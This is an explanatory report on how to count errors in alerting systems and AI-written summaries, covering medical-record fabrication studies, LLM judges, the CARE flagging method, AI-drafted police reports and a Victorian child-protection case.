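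Ancker and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in real clinics. Among 112 primary care clinicians, acceptance of reminders in electronic records fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a patient visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders probably involved sicker patients and busier doctors, so the reminders may not have caused the whole drop. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had set off so many spurious ones (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021).

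Police who find nothing after seven of every eight alerts have reason to search less carefully after the next one. If they do, they will confirm fewer shootings even when the software is just as accurate, and the audits will understate its precision. But Chicago's inspector general found that some officers, in reports explaining why they stopped someone, had cited the overall number of ShotSpotter alerts in the area. They were treating mostly unconfirmed alerts as evidence about anyone who happened to be there.

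### What an error statement for alerts must contain

A city or hospital buying an alerting system needs to know its precision, its recall and the number of alerts its staff will have to check. The two outside measurements supply most of this:

| Item | ShotSpotter, New York, June 2023 | Epic's original model, Michigan, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a true event | A shooting that police confirmed in their initial investigation | A hospital stay that met the researchers' criteria for sepsis |
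| Alert volume | 940 alerts | 6,971 of 38,455 stays |
| Correct alerts | 122 confirmed | 843 |
| False alarms | 47 unfounded | 6,128 |
| Unconfirmed alerts | 771 | None in the published count |
| Misses | No count published for the month | 1,709 |
| Who measured | City auditors, from police records | University researchers, from patient records |

The statement should list unconfirmed alerts separately and give the precision both with and without them. Dropping them would also mislead. In New York, it would give a precision of 72% (122 confirmed alerts out of 169), even though responders also went out for the 771 unconfirmed alerts.

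To estimate how many shootings a system misses, a city could count how many of the outdoor shootings that callers reported and police confirmed also triggered an alert. This would probably underestimate the misses, because a loud shooting on a busy street is easier for both neighbours and microphones to detect. Hospital records of gunshot wounds and staged test shots would help correct this. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* describes a study that combined 911 calls, the company's tracking workbook and the city's public data, so a city can combine such records.

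The definition of a true event needs to be exact and to state what the system isn't meant to detect. New York's contract covers only unsilenced outdoor gunfire from rounds larger than .25 calibre. Edgeworth's reports put the lower limit at 25 mm, the bore of a cannon, which would exclude practically every gun that criminals use. This is surely a mistake, but anyone who applied the definition literally could excuse almost any missed gunshot.

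The statement should also break down results by site and date. ShotSpotter met New York's target in every borough except Manhattan in 2022, and a citywide average would have hidden that failure. The statement should identify both who collected the data and who did the calculations. Edgeworth was a separate company and its calculations may well be right, but it could count only the errors that customers had reported and SoundThinking had accepted.

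## Counting errors in summaries of medical records

Errors in a summary are easier to count than errors in gunshot alerts, because somebody can compare the summary with its source, while police often cannot find out what set off an alert. If an AI-written note lists a penicillin allergy, a doctor can look for it in the transcript of the consultation. Clinicians have checked thousands of AI-written sentences in this way.

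*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI summaries of medical records, cites fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because some systems are worse than others and partly because researchers have counted different things.

### Checking a summary against its source

To find fabrications, a checker splits the summary into claims and looks for each one in the source. To find omissions, the checker lists the important facts in the source and looks for each one in the summary.

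The measured error rate depends on the size of the unit counted. "Takes 5 mg of ramipril daily for high blood pressure" contains four claims: a drug, a dose, a frequency and a reason. If only the dose is wrong, a checker who counts claims records an error rate of 25%, while one who counts sentences records 100%. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a test that split nurses' notes into claims. The paper reports both the average share of unsupported claims and the share of notes with at least one. The second figure is a useful addition because a nurse who relies on a whole note needs to know how often notes contain any error.

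In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors sentence by sentence. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each producing notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and marked any the transcript did not support. They also marked every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, of which 191 (1.47%) contained a fabrication. Of the 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant but left out of the notes.

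The omission rate is harder to interpret because nobody expects a note to include every sentence of a conversation. Dividing the number of omissions by the number of important sentences alone can give a very different figure. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two doctors checked AI summaries of 16 hospital stays. One judged 591 of the 1,808 source sentences important and found that the summaries had left out 264 of these, or 15% of all the sentences and 45% of the important ones.

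### Why 1.5% and 42% are closer than they look

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to summarise doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. They found at least one fabrication in 42% of the summaries, a rate that sounds nearly thirty times worse than the previous study's.

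| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Transcripts of mock consultations | Doctors' notes on real emergency visits |
| Model | GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPT-4, June 2023 version |
| Texts checked | 450 notes | 100 summaries |
| Checkers | Two doctors, then a senior clinician | Two emergency medicine residents, then a senior physician |
| Fabrications | 1.47% of note sentences | 42% of summaries |
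| Omissions | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 47% of summaries |

The two fabrication rates have different units. If every sentence carries the same independent risk of error, the conversion is:

share of documents with an error = 1 − (1 − error rate per sentence)^(number of sentences)

If each sentence has a 1.5% chance of containing an error, and errors occur independently, a 30-sentence note has a 1 − 0.985^30, or about 36%, chance of containing at least one. The notes that doctors checked in Asgari's study averaged 29 sentences, so even this low rate could mean that about a third of them contained a fabrication.

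The 450 notes contained 191 fabrications, so 42% of the notes would have had one if no note had more than one. The true share was probably lower, because errors tend to cluster. If the fabrications came in groups of three, only 14% of the notes would have had any. In one experiment, 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 fabrications, an average of about two per note.

The conversion also can't explain all the differences between the studies. The emergency summaries had a median length of 235 words, or perhaps 16 sentences. An error rate of 1.5% per sentence would put a fabrication in only about 21% of them, half the share that Williams and colleagues found.

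The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps with invented ones, which accounted for 15 of the 48 fabrications that the researchers classified. Another common type was follow-up advice that the doctor had not written down, although it was often appropriate. When the researchers excluded both types, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. A hospital that uses the original notes should see fewer fabrications of the first type.

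The studies also defined fabrication differently. Asgari and colleagues included sentences that reversed something in the transcript, which are called distortions in this report. Williams and colleagues counted contradictions separately, as inaccuracies, and found them in 10% of summaries. Counting them as fabrications would widen the gap between the studies.

For omissions, the conversion gives an implausibly high rate. The transcripts averaged 110 sentences, so a rate of 3.45% per sentence implies that about 98% of the notes were missing something, compared with 47% of the emergency summaries. Asgari's doctors probably expected notes to include more detail. If we count only the omissions they graded as major, the formula also gives 47%, though the close match is partly luck.

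The prompt also affected the number of errors. Using the same model, Asgari and colleagues found 3 fabrications in 25 notes with one of their best setups and 54 with their worst. The worst setup had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, a step meant to make the notes more precise. An error statement for a summarising tool should therefore identify the prompt and workflow as well as the model.

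The preprint of *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, by Asgari and colleagues, lists all its authors at Tortus AI, a London company. The published version describes the first prompts as the ones "in our product". The company had an interest in reporting low error rates, but it published its unfavorable results along with the favorable ones.

### Grading severity

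A misspelt street name and a wrong diagnosis count equally in an error rate, so both teams also graded severity. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They found that 44% of fabrications and 17% of omissions were major. The average fabrication was therefore more likely to cause harm, as they concluded, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by 286 to 84.

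The company then graded the major errors by their possible consequences, using a scale inspired by medical device certification. The scale combines the severity of an injury with the number of patients affected, so a single death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic".

A senior physician scored each error in the emergency summaries from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). Omissions averaged 0.67 and fabrications 0.42. The harmless follow-up advice presumably lowered the average for fabrications.

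The average score over all errors was low, at 0.57 out of 7, but a few errors were dangerous. One summary said that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine, and this error scored 6. Two omissions scored 4, which means potential for permanent harm. One left out that staff had activated the emergency procedure for strokes, and the other left out the pressure measured in a patient's eye. A hospital learns more from the number of errors with potential for permanent harm, three in 100 summaries, than from the average score.

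These scores depend on the judgement of one physician. Another summary left out a concern about an overdose of Tylenol, a painkiller that can destroy the liver, yet the physician scored that omission below 4. The notes may have justified the score, but other doctors could easily disagree. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study of health advice in Nigeria, clinicians agreed less about safety than about the other qualities they rated.

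### Agreement between annotators

If two doctors mark different sentences as errors, the error rate depends on which doctor checked the summary. Researchers therefore have two people check the same text independently and measure how often they agree.

Plain percentages make agreement look better than it is, because most sentences are correct. The two doctors who checked the 16 hospital summaries for Bedi and colleagues gave the same verdict on 218 of 228 sentences, or 96%. But one doctor marked 12 sentences as fabrications and the other marked 6, and only 4 of those sentences were marked by both. If the second doctor had marked none, they would still have agreed on 95% of the sentences.

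Two common measures correct for this. The F1 score ignores the sentences that both doctors passed:

F1 = 2 × errors marked by both ÷ (errors marked by A + errors marked by B)

Here it is 2 × 4 ÷ (12 + 6), or 0.44. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who marked 12 and 6 of 228 sentences at random would agree on about 92%, so kappa is (0.956 − 0.924) ÷ (1 − 0.924), or 0.42, which is moderate agreement at best. Williams and colleagues reported only raw agreement, of 92% to 96%, so it is hard to tell how often their reviewers independently found the same errors.

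The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many fabrications both doctors missed. The first doctor marked 4 of the second doctor's 6, which suggests that the first doctor finds about two thirds of all fabrications. Since the first doctor marked 12, the total would be about 18. The two lists together contain 14, so both doctors would have missed about 4. This estimate assumes that every mark was right and that all fabrications are equally easy to spot, which is doubtful, but a single doctor's count is probably too low.

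The doctors agreed more about omissions in the hospital summaries (F1 of 0.85) than in notes of ordinary doctor's visits (F1 of 0.72), where they disagreed more about what mattered.

### How many summaries to check

Suppose a hospital checks 300 randomly chosen AI summaries and finds no serious errors. The true rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 clean summaries in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so at 95% confidence the hospital can rule out only higher rates. In general:

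highest plausible rate after n clean checks ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hospital that writes 1,000 summaries a day could therefore still be sending out ten a day with a serious error. To rule out a serious error rate above 0.1%, it would need to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors. If its checkers notice only half of all serious errors, it would need to check about 6,000. As models improve and serious errors become rarer, measuring the error rate takes more checks.

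Published samples are much smaller. Asgari and colleagues found no major omissions in 25 notes from one of their best setups. The first version of that setup had 61, so the improvement is real, but up to 11% of notes could still contain a major omission. The 95% interval for Williams and colleagues' 42% fabrication rate is about 32% to 52%.

Checking many sentences in a few documents doesn't solve the problem, because errors in sentences about the same patient tend to occur together. The 12,999 sentences came from only 25 consultations at a time. Reusing the same consultations while improving the prompt also tends to make the final result look too good, because some of the changes may suit only those patients. Williams and colleagues avoided this by developing their prompt on 100 visits and testing it on 100 others.

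Small samples also weaken comparisons with human writers. Asgari and colleagues cited an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions. Their own AI setup that produced no major omissions averaged 0.12 fabrications and 2.2 omissions per note. That would be better than the human result, but the earlier study may have used different criteria, and the AI result was among the best of 18 experiments.

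Studies in which the same people rated human and AI summaries have had mixed results. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and AI-written notes scored 4.52. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in correctness between summaries of research by specialists (9.14 out of 10) and those by a Claude Sonnet model (9.12). Reviewers deducted a point for each flaw, so the specialists' summaries averaged nearly one flaw each.

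### Overstated certainty

A checker who looks only for invented names and numbers will miss many distortions. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments to questions about particular court cases. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one error.

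Most of these errors overstated what the documents supported. The tools reported a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact. They also described documents as written "for a general audience" when nothing in the text showed this. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

If a relative suspects that a patient has stopped taking his insulin, a summary of the medical record could likewise state this as fact. A checker has to ask who made the claim and how sure they were, as well as whether the topic appears in the source.

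NotebookLM, which cites a passage for its claims, had errors in 2 of 15 answers (13%), compared with 40% for the other two tools. This may reflect a real advantage, but if all three were equally reliable, chance would produce a result this favourable to NotebookLM about one time in 14. One researcher did all the annotation, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators.

### AI models as judges

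Paying doctors to check thousands of sentences is expensive, so many researchers use another AI model instead. This judge model receives the source and the summary and labels each claim in the summary as supported or unsupported. Its mistakes affect the measured error rate.

Different judges can give very different error counts for the same text. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, compared the errors that people and AI models marked in short AI-written hotel descriptions. For hotels with longer source texts, two sets of human annotators marked 176 and 154 errors. GPT-4o marked 258, often for nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 marked 85. o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate. The models marked more errors when the researchers told them to be more lenient.

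The human annotators were also a poor standard, so low agreement between them and the AI judge is weak evidence about the judge's accuracy. Only 24% of these paid online workers passed simple attention checks, and when in-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors, they found that 32 were not errors.

Bedi and colleagues had a better standard, because two doctors checked the same sentences as GPT-5. On whether a summary sentence had support, GPT-5 and the doctors reached an F1 of 0.97. However, this score treats a supported sentence as the thing to find. About 95% of the sentences had support, so a judge that approved every sentence without reading it would also have scored about 0.97. The researchers acknowledge the problem and also report F1 scores for finding errors:

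| Document | Error | Doctor and doctor | GPT-5 and doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of doctor's visits | Fabrication | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Notes of doctor's visits | Omission | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Summaries of hospital stays | Fabrication | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Summaries of hospital stays | Omission | 0.85 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 was nearly as good as a second doctor at finding omissions. The doctors did not agree very well with each other about fabrications in hospital summaries, and GPT-5 agreed with them about as well as they did with each other. It did clearly worse on fabrications in the visit notes. One doctor marked 32, and GPT-5 found 16 of those plus 6 that the doctor had not marked. Its total of 22 was about a third lower than the doctor's.

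A hospital can correct such a count if doctors check random samples of both the sentences the judge flagged and those it approved. Checking only flagged sentences would not reveal the 16 fabrications that GPT-5 missed.

### How CARE sets its thresholds

A judge that scores each sentence still needs a threshold to decide which ones a clinician should check. Developers often pick 0.5 or whatever worked best in a test, and neither choice limits how many errors get through. CARE (Conformal Assessment for Risk Evaluation), which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind published in June 2026, sets the thresholds so that missed errors stay below a chosen limit. It leaves the summary unchanged and adds flags, red for summary sentences that may be fabrications and blue for source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out.

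CARE works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 labels a set of calibration documents. It marks each summary sentence as supported or not, and each source sentence as important or not and as covered by the summary or not. An omission is a source sentence that is important but not covered.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, scores the same sentences for support, importance and coverage. It rates each sentence five times as 0, 0.5 or 1, and CARE averages the ratings.
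3. CARE compares the scores with GPT-5's labels and chooses the thresholds.
4. GPT-5-mini scores the sentences of new documents, and CARE flags those on the wrong side of the thresholds.

For fabrications, CARE uses a method called conformal risk control. It flags every summary sentence whose support score is at or below a threshold, and counts a document as a failure if even one fabrication goes unflagged. It then picks the lowest threshold, which gives the fewest flags, that satisfies:

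(failures among the calibration documents + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration documents and α is the chosen limit, which was 15% in the main tests. With 350 documents, the threshold may leave at most 51 failures, since 52 ÷ 351 is just under 15%. Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next, unseen document as a failure. If that document comes from the same population as the others, this guarantees that the expected chance of an unflagged fabrication is at most 15%.

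CARE needs two thresholds to detect omissions, because it should flag a source sentence only if the sentence seems both important and missing from the summary. Setting the thresholds one at a time doesn't work. When the researchers calibrated the importance threshold and then added an untested one for coverage, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%.

CARE therefore tests pairs of thresholds from a grid of 441, in an order fixed in advance that starts with the pairs that flag the most. A pair passes if CARE can conclude with 95% confidence that the average share of a document's omissions that go unflagged is at most 15%. CARE stops at the first pair that fails and uses the pair that flags the fewest sentences among those that passed.

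This test needs at least 19 calibration documents, for the same reason that 300 clean summaries can't rule out an error rate below 1%. If the true share of missed omissions were 15%, the chance of seeing none missed in 18 documents could be as high as 0.85^18, or 5.4%, which is too high for the test. With too few documents, CARE flags the entire source.

### Results and workload

The researchers tested CARE on five kinds of document, repeating each test with 100 random divisions into calibration and test documents. Average failures stayed below 15% in every case:

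| Document | Average source sentences | Summaries with an unflagged fabrication | Summary sentences flagged | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's visit | 52 | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital stay | 115 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Chest X-ray report | 8 | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Discharge from hospital | 359 | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
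| Research article | 169 | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

CARE's fabrication flags are useful. They caught 83% to 95% of the fabrications that GPT-5 labelled, while marking at most a quarter of the sentences. The published rates imply a precision of roughly 22% to 49%, so a clinician would check two to five flagged sentences for each real fabrication. Rejecting whole summaries instead, under the same limit, would have discarded 28% to 84% of them.

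Omissions are a much bigger problem in long documents. For a typical discharge, CARE flags 236 of 359 source sentences, so reading them all saves a clinician little time over reading the whole record. Because doctors copy old notes into new ones, about a fifth of the flagged sentences repeat text that CARE has already flagged, and hiding these repeats would help.

The limit on omissions is also weaker than it sounds because it applies to the average share of omissions left unflagged. A document with 20 omissions, one of them unflagged, counts as only a 5% failure. In the three longer kinds of document, 56% to 94% of documents still had at least one unflagged omission. That could be acceptable for a summary that a specialist will compare with the full record, but not for a list of drugs that a patient takes home.

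CARE can meet the limit even with a poor judge. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, it could reach the limit for fabrications in visit notes and hospital summaries only by flagging every sentence. The guarantee held, but the flags didn't show which sentences contained fabrications. The guarantee doesn't cover whether clinicians notice and correct the errors that CARE flags.

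### Limits of the guarantee

CARE's guarantee applies to errors as labeled by GPT-5. When the researchers applied the thresholds to the 46 documents that doctors had checked, CARE flagged 88% of the fabrications the doctors had marked. But in the visit notes, it missed an average of 21% of the omissions one doctor marked, above the 15% limit, and 7% of those the other marked. These results cover only 15 or 16 documents of each kind, most of which CARE had also used for calibration.

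GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini come from the same family and may miss the same errors. A fabrication that both models score as supported never counts as a failure during calibration, so the threshold doesn't adjust for it. The researchers simulated the worst case by deleting the labels for fabrications that GPT-5-mini had also scored as supported. The share of discharge summaries with an unflagged fabrication rose from 13% to 27%. Calibrating with doctors' labels would avoid this problem, and many hospitals could do it, since 50 to 100 documents are enough to achieve most of CARE's reduction in workload.

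The guarantee also applies only to the average across all documents. Suppose a tenth of patients speak through an interpreter, and CARE misses a fabrication in 60% of their summaries and 10% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then 15% and the guarantee holds, although the flags are nearly useless for patients who use an interpreter.

The guarantee weakens further when new documents differ from the calibration set. The formula assumes that the next document is as likely to be difficult as any calibration document. This is no longer true if a hospital calibrates CARE on one clinic's notes and then adds another clinic. Suppose 12% of the first clinic's summaries contain an unflagged fabrication. If the second clinic supplies 40% of the documents and 30% of its summaries contain one, the overall rate rises to about 19%, while the thresholds and the stated limit stay the same.

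The language of the notes could affect the error rate. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a model extracted clues about patients from interview notes. The text did not support 30.2% of the clues when the notes were in Korean, compared with 13.4% when they were translated into English. Bedi and colleagues found that CARE itself became less reliable when they applied its thresholds to another medical field or to documents of a different length without recalibrating.

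The number of flags may not show such a change, because the fabrications that matter are the ones CARE doesn't flag. To detect it, a hospital has to check a fresh random sample of summaries, including sentences without flags.

CARE also needs to be recalibrated for each new summarising model. The researchers mainly used Llama 3.3, and when they recalibrated CARE for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed errors stayed below the limit. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the GPT-4 version in the two clinical counts dates from 2023. Comparable counts by clinicians for models released in 2026 do not seem to exist yet. Newer models may well fabricate less, but they may not omit much less. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the share of summaries with a fabrication fell from 64% to 42%, while the share with an omission fell only from 50% to 47%.

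## Police and child-protection reports drafted by AI

Doctors could count the errors in AI summaries of medical records because they had both the AI's text and its source. Police who draft reports with AI usually have the source, a body-camera recording, and the signed report. But Axon designed the most popular drafting tool, Draft One, not to store the AI's draft. Anyone who later finds an error in a signed report may be unable to tell whether the AI or the officer made it. Investigators in Victoria, Australia, had a similar problem with a child-protection report written with ChatGPT.

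### From body-camera audio to a signed report

Axon, which makes police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model from OpenAI turns the transcript into an account of the incident within seconds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the tool doesn't process the video. It therefore can't detect a threatening gesture unless somebody mentions it aloud.

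The draft contains bracketed placeholders, which the officer must replace with more detail or delete. After correcting the text, the officer signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that the officer has reviewed it, then pastes the text into the department's records system.

Police departments can adjust several safeguards in Axon's Draft One. By default, the tool handled only minor incidents, excluding felonies and arrests, according to Axon's announcement, reproduced in The WinePress's *Police Are Now Using Chat-GPT To Write-Up Reports From AI-Powered Body Cameras* (2024). Departments could extend it to serious cases. Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports* notes that Fresno, California, limited its trial to misdemeanours.

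In WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, police in Warren, Michigan, demonstrated two other safeguards. Officers must write at least 10% of each narrative, and the software inserts obvious errors for them to delete, such as a suspect's "convincing alibi involving a time loop".

None of these safeguards checks whether a statement is true. An officer could probably reach 10% by filling in the placeholders, without changing any of the AI's sentences. A planted error such as a time loop tests whether the officer read the draft, but the officer can spot it without watching the recording. A realistic error, such as a swapped witness name, would better test whether the officer checked the facts, but the software would have to remove it reliably if the officer missed it. Safeguards can also malfunction. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had, on at least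 three occasions, let officers bypass the protections against submitting unread drafts.

DonanımHaber's Turkish-language *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu* reports that by July 2026, Axon claimed 600 departments had used Draft One for 600,000 reports and saved about 300,000 hours. The estimate comes from customer surveys and amounts to half an hour per report. But Ian Adams, who led a University of South Carolina study, told WXYZ that the tool saved officers no time because they still had to verify the drafts and correct mistakes. A department may report large savings because its drafts are good or because its officers check them very little.

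### The officer who became a frog

In December 2025, an AI-written report in Heber City, Utah, stated that a police officer had turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software treated its dialogue as part of the incident. In FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant said the error taught the department "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports".

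The department was testing Draft One and a rival, Code Four, and FOX 13 did not say which one wrote the sentence. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) mentions only an AI program. Sims names Draft One in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer* and adds that the officer caught the error before submitting the report.

Anyone could tell without hearing the recording that the claim about an officer turning into a frog was false. If the film had been a thriller, the same fault could have attributed a character's threat to someone in the room. The officer would have had to remember the scene well or play the recording to notice the error. Checking the report against the transcript might not have helped, because the film's dialogue was in the audio and could have been transcribed too.

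Draft One made a more plausible error in Australia, according to Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*. It wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body-camera footage the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that". Police caught the error because they were testing the tool on a past case and an officer reviewed the footage. An officer who uses the tool to save time has less reason to review the footage.

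Another possible error, raised by EFF, is that someone says "yeah" to show they are listening and the AI records it as agreement or even a confession. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept AI-drafted narratives. They say the tools sometimes confuse witnesses' names and add officers who were not at the scene, DonanımHaber reports.

Officers may also check drafts less carefully after dozens have seemed accurate. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warned of this in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). His warning is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

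### What disappears with the draft

An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that the company doesn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. According to EFF, the draft disappears when the officer closes the window. Axon's logs show that an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting, but not what the AI wrote or what the officer edited.

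Some departments could not list the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon tracked which reports officers wrote with the tool, and it exported the data for the police in Frederick when they struggled to answer a records request.

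In response to the findings in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report, and that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which departments have long saved only the final version. An Axon official also said that nobody requires officers to save every draft they type in a word processor.

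The comparison holds for responsibility, because the officer answers for the signed text either way. But it doesn't help anyone find out where errors come from. Unlike a report the officer typed alone, one drafted with Draft One mixes the officer's words with text generated by the software, and the signed version doesn't show which is which.

A department can still compare signed reports with recordings and count the remaining errors. But this count combines three quantities:

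errors in signed reports = errors in drafts × (1 − share that officers correct) + errors that officers add

Auditors need the AI drafts as well as the signed reports to tell how many errors the tool made and how many officers corrected. Suppose an audit of 1,000 signed reports finds 50 errors, none of them added by officers. The drafts may have contained only those 50, which would mean that the tool is fairly good but officers approve whatever it writes. Or the drafts may have contained 1,000 errors, of which officers corrected 95%, which would mean that the tool is bad but the officers are careful. In that case, if officers became less careful and corrected only 80%, the signed reports would contain 200 errors.

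The department could generate new drafts from old recordings and check those. This would be a useful test of the current software, but the model may have changed since the original report and may write different text each time. The new drafts also can't show what officers corrected in the old ones.

### A child-protection report written with ChatGPT

In about September 2023, a child-protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report on a child for the state's Children's Court, which uses such reports to decide whether children need protection. The child's parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, found that the report contradicted itself about the child's doll. One passage said the father had used the doll for sexual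 purposes, but a later passage presented it as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys".

The report presented evidence of danger as evidence of good care. Unlike the frog, the phrase "age-appropriate toys" would look normal in most child-protection reports, so only a reader who knew the case could see the problem. The worker's manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week later, a lawyer for the department read it before a hearing and noticed odd language and a weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change the court's decisions about the child.

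The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. The department could not check this, because its logs recorded visits to the website but not what staff typed or received. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names. Names appeared throughout the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed and reinserted them all. OVIC also attributed the passage about the doll to ChatGPT, because no human practitioner could reasonably be expected to write it. That attribution is likely correct but not certain, because nobody had ChatGPT's original answer.

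The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them (13%). Reviewers looked for clues such as American spelling and overly positive descriptions of parents, and they sometimes disagreed about whether ChatGPT or poor practice explained a passage. They would have missed AI text that someone had edited well, so the 13% is not a rate of AI use. It is not an error rate either. Across the whole department, nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023. The department asked them how they used it, and ten replied.

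### The regulator's reasoning and order

OVIC assessed the department under two of Victoria's privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure. It considered how sensitive the information was, what harm errors or leaks could cause, and whether the department could have foreseen the risks. Child-protection files are extremely sensitive, and a mistake can affect where a child lives. The department should have known about ChatGPT's risks by then.

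At the time, the department had general policies on technology and privacy but no specific rules on generative AI, no training on it for ordinary staff, and no technical limits on access. OVIC found that the department had seriously breached both principles.

By 2024 the department had issued guidance on generative AI that the regulator considered broadly fit for purpose. But the department still could not see how its staff used the tools, and OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". It ordered the department to:

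1. forbid child-protection staff to use external AI text tools for their work
2. block 15 named services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini
3. scan regularly for similar tools to block
4. prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot
5. notify the regulator when it had taken each step
6. report on how well the measures worked every six months from March 2025 to September 2026

The blocks had to remain until November 5, 2026, unless the department could show that better controls had made them unnecessary. The department accepted that it had breached both principles but called the case an isolated incident. Blocking is easier to verify than careful editing, and it stops staff from sending families' details to an outside company. But a worker can still use a personal phone, and the regulator didn't order the department to measure how many errors its reports contain.

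### California's and Utah's laws

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on May 7, 2025, and California's *Penal Code section 13663*, created by SB 524, followed on January 1, 2026. Both laws require police to disclose AI use and certify their reports, but only California's requires the records needed to trace an error.

| | California | Utah |
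|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A fixed sentence that AI wrote all or part of the report, plus the name of each AI program | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content |
| Certification | The officer signs that the facts are true and correct | The author certifies having reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First AI draft | The agency keeps it as long as the final report | No requirement |
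| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which video and audio it drew on | No requirement |
| Tools covered | Those that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | All generative AI |

A California prosecutor who doubts a sentence in a report can use the draft to see whether the AI wrote it, and the audit trail to find the recording to check it against. A judge can use the same records to question an officer's testimony. A police chief can compare a sample of drafts, signed reports and recordings to calculate how often the AI makes errors and how often officers correct them. In Utah, prosecutors, judges and police chiefs can learn from the required records only that AI contributed to a report and that its author claims to have checked it.

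California's law still has gaps. It requires the agency to identify the recording but doesn't itself require the agency to keep it. The agency has to keep only the first draft, so any later drafts can be deleted. AWAttorneys' *SB 524* notes that the law doesn't cover every use of AI. An officer who copied a result from a Copilot search, as happened in the West Midlands, would probably not have to disclose it in California but would in Utah.

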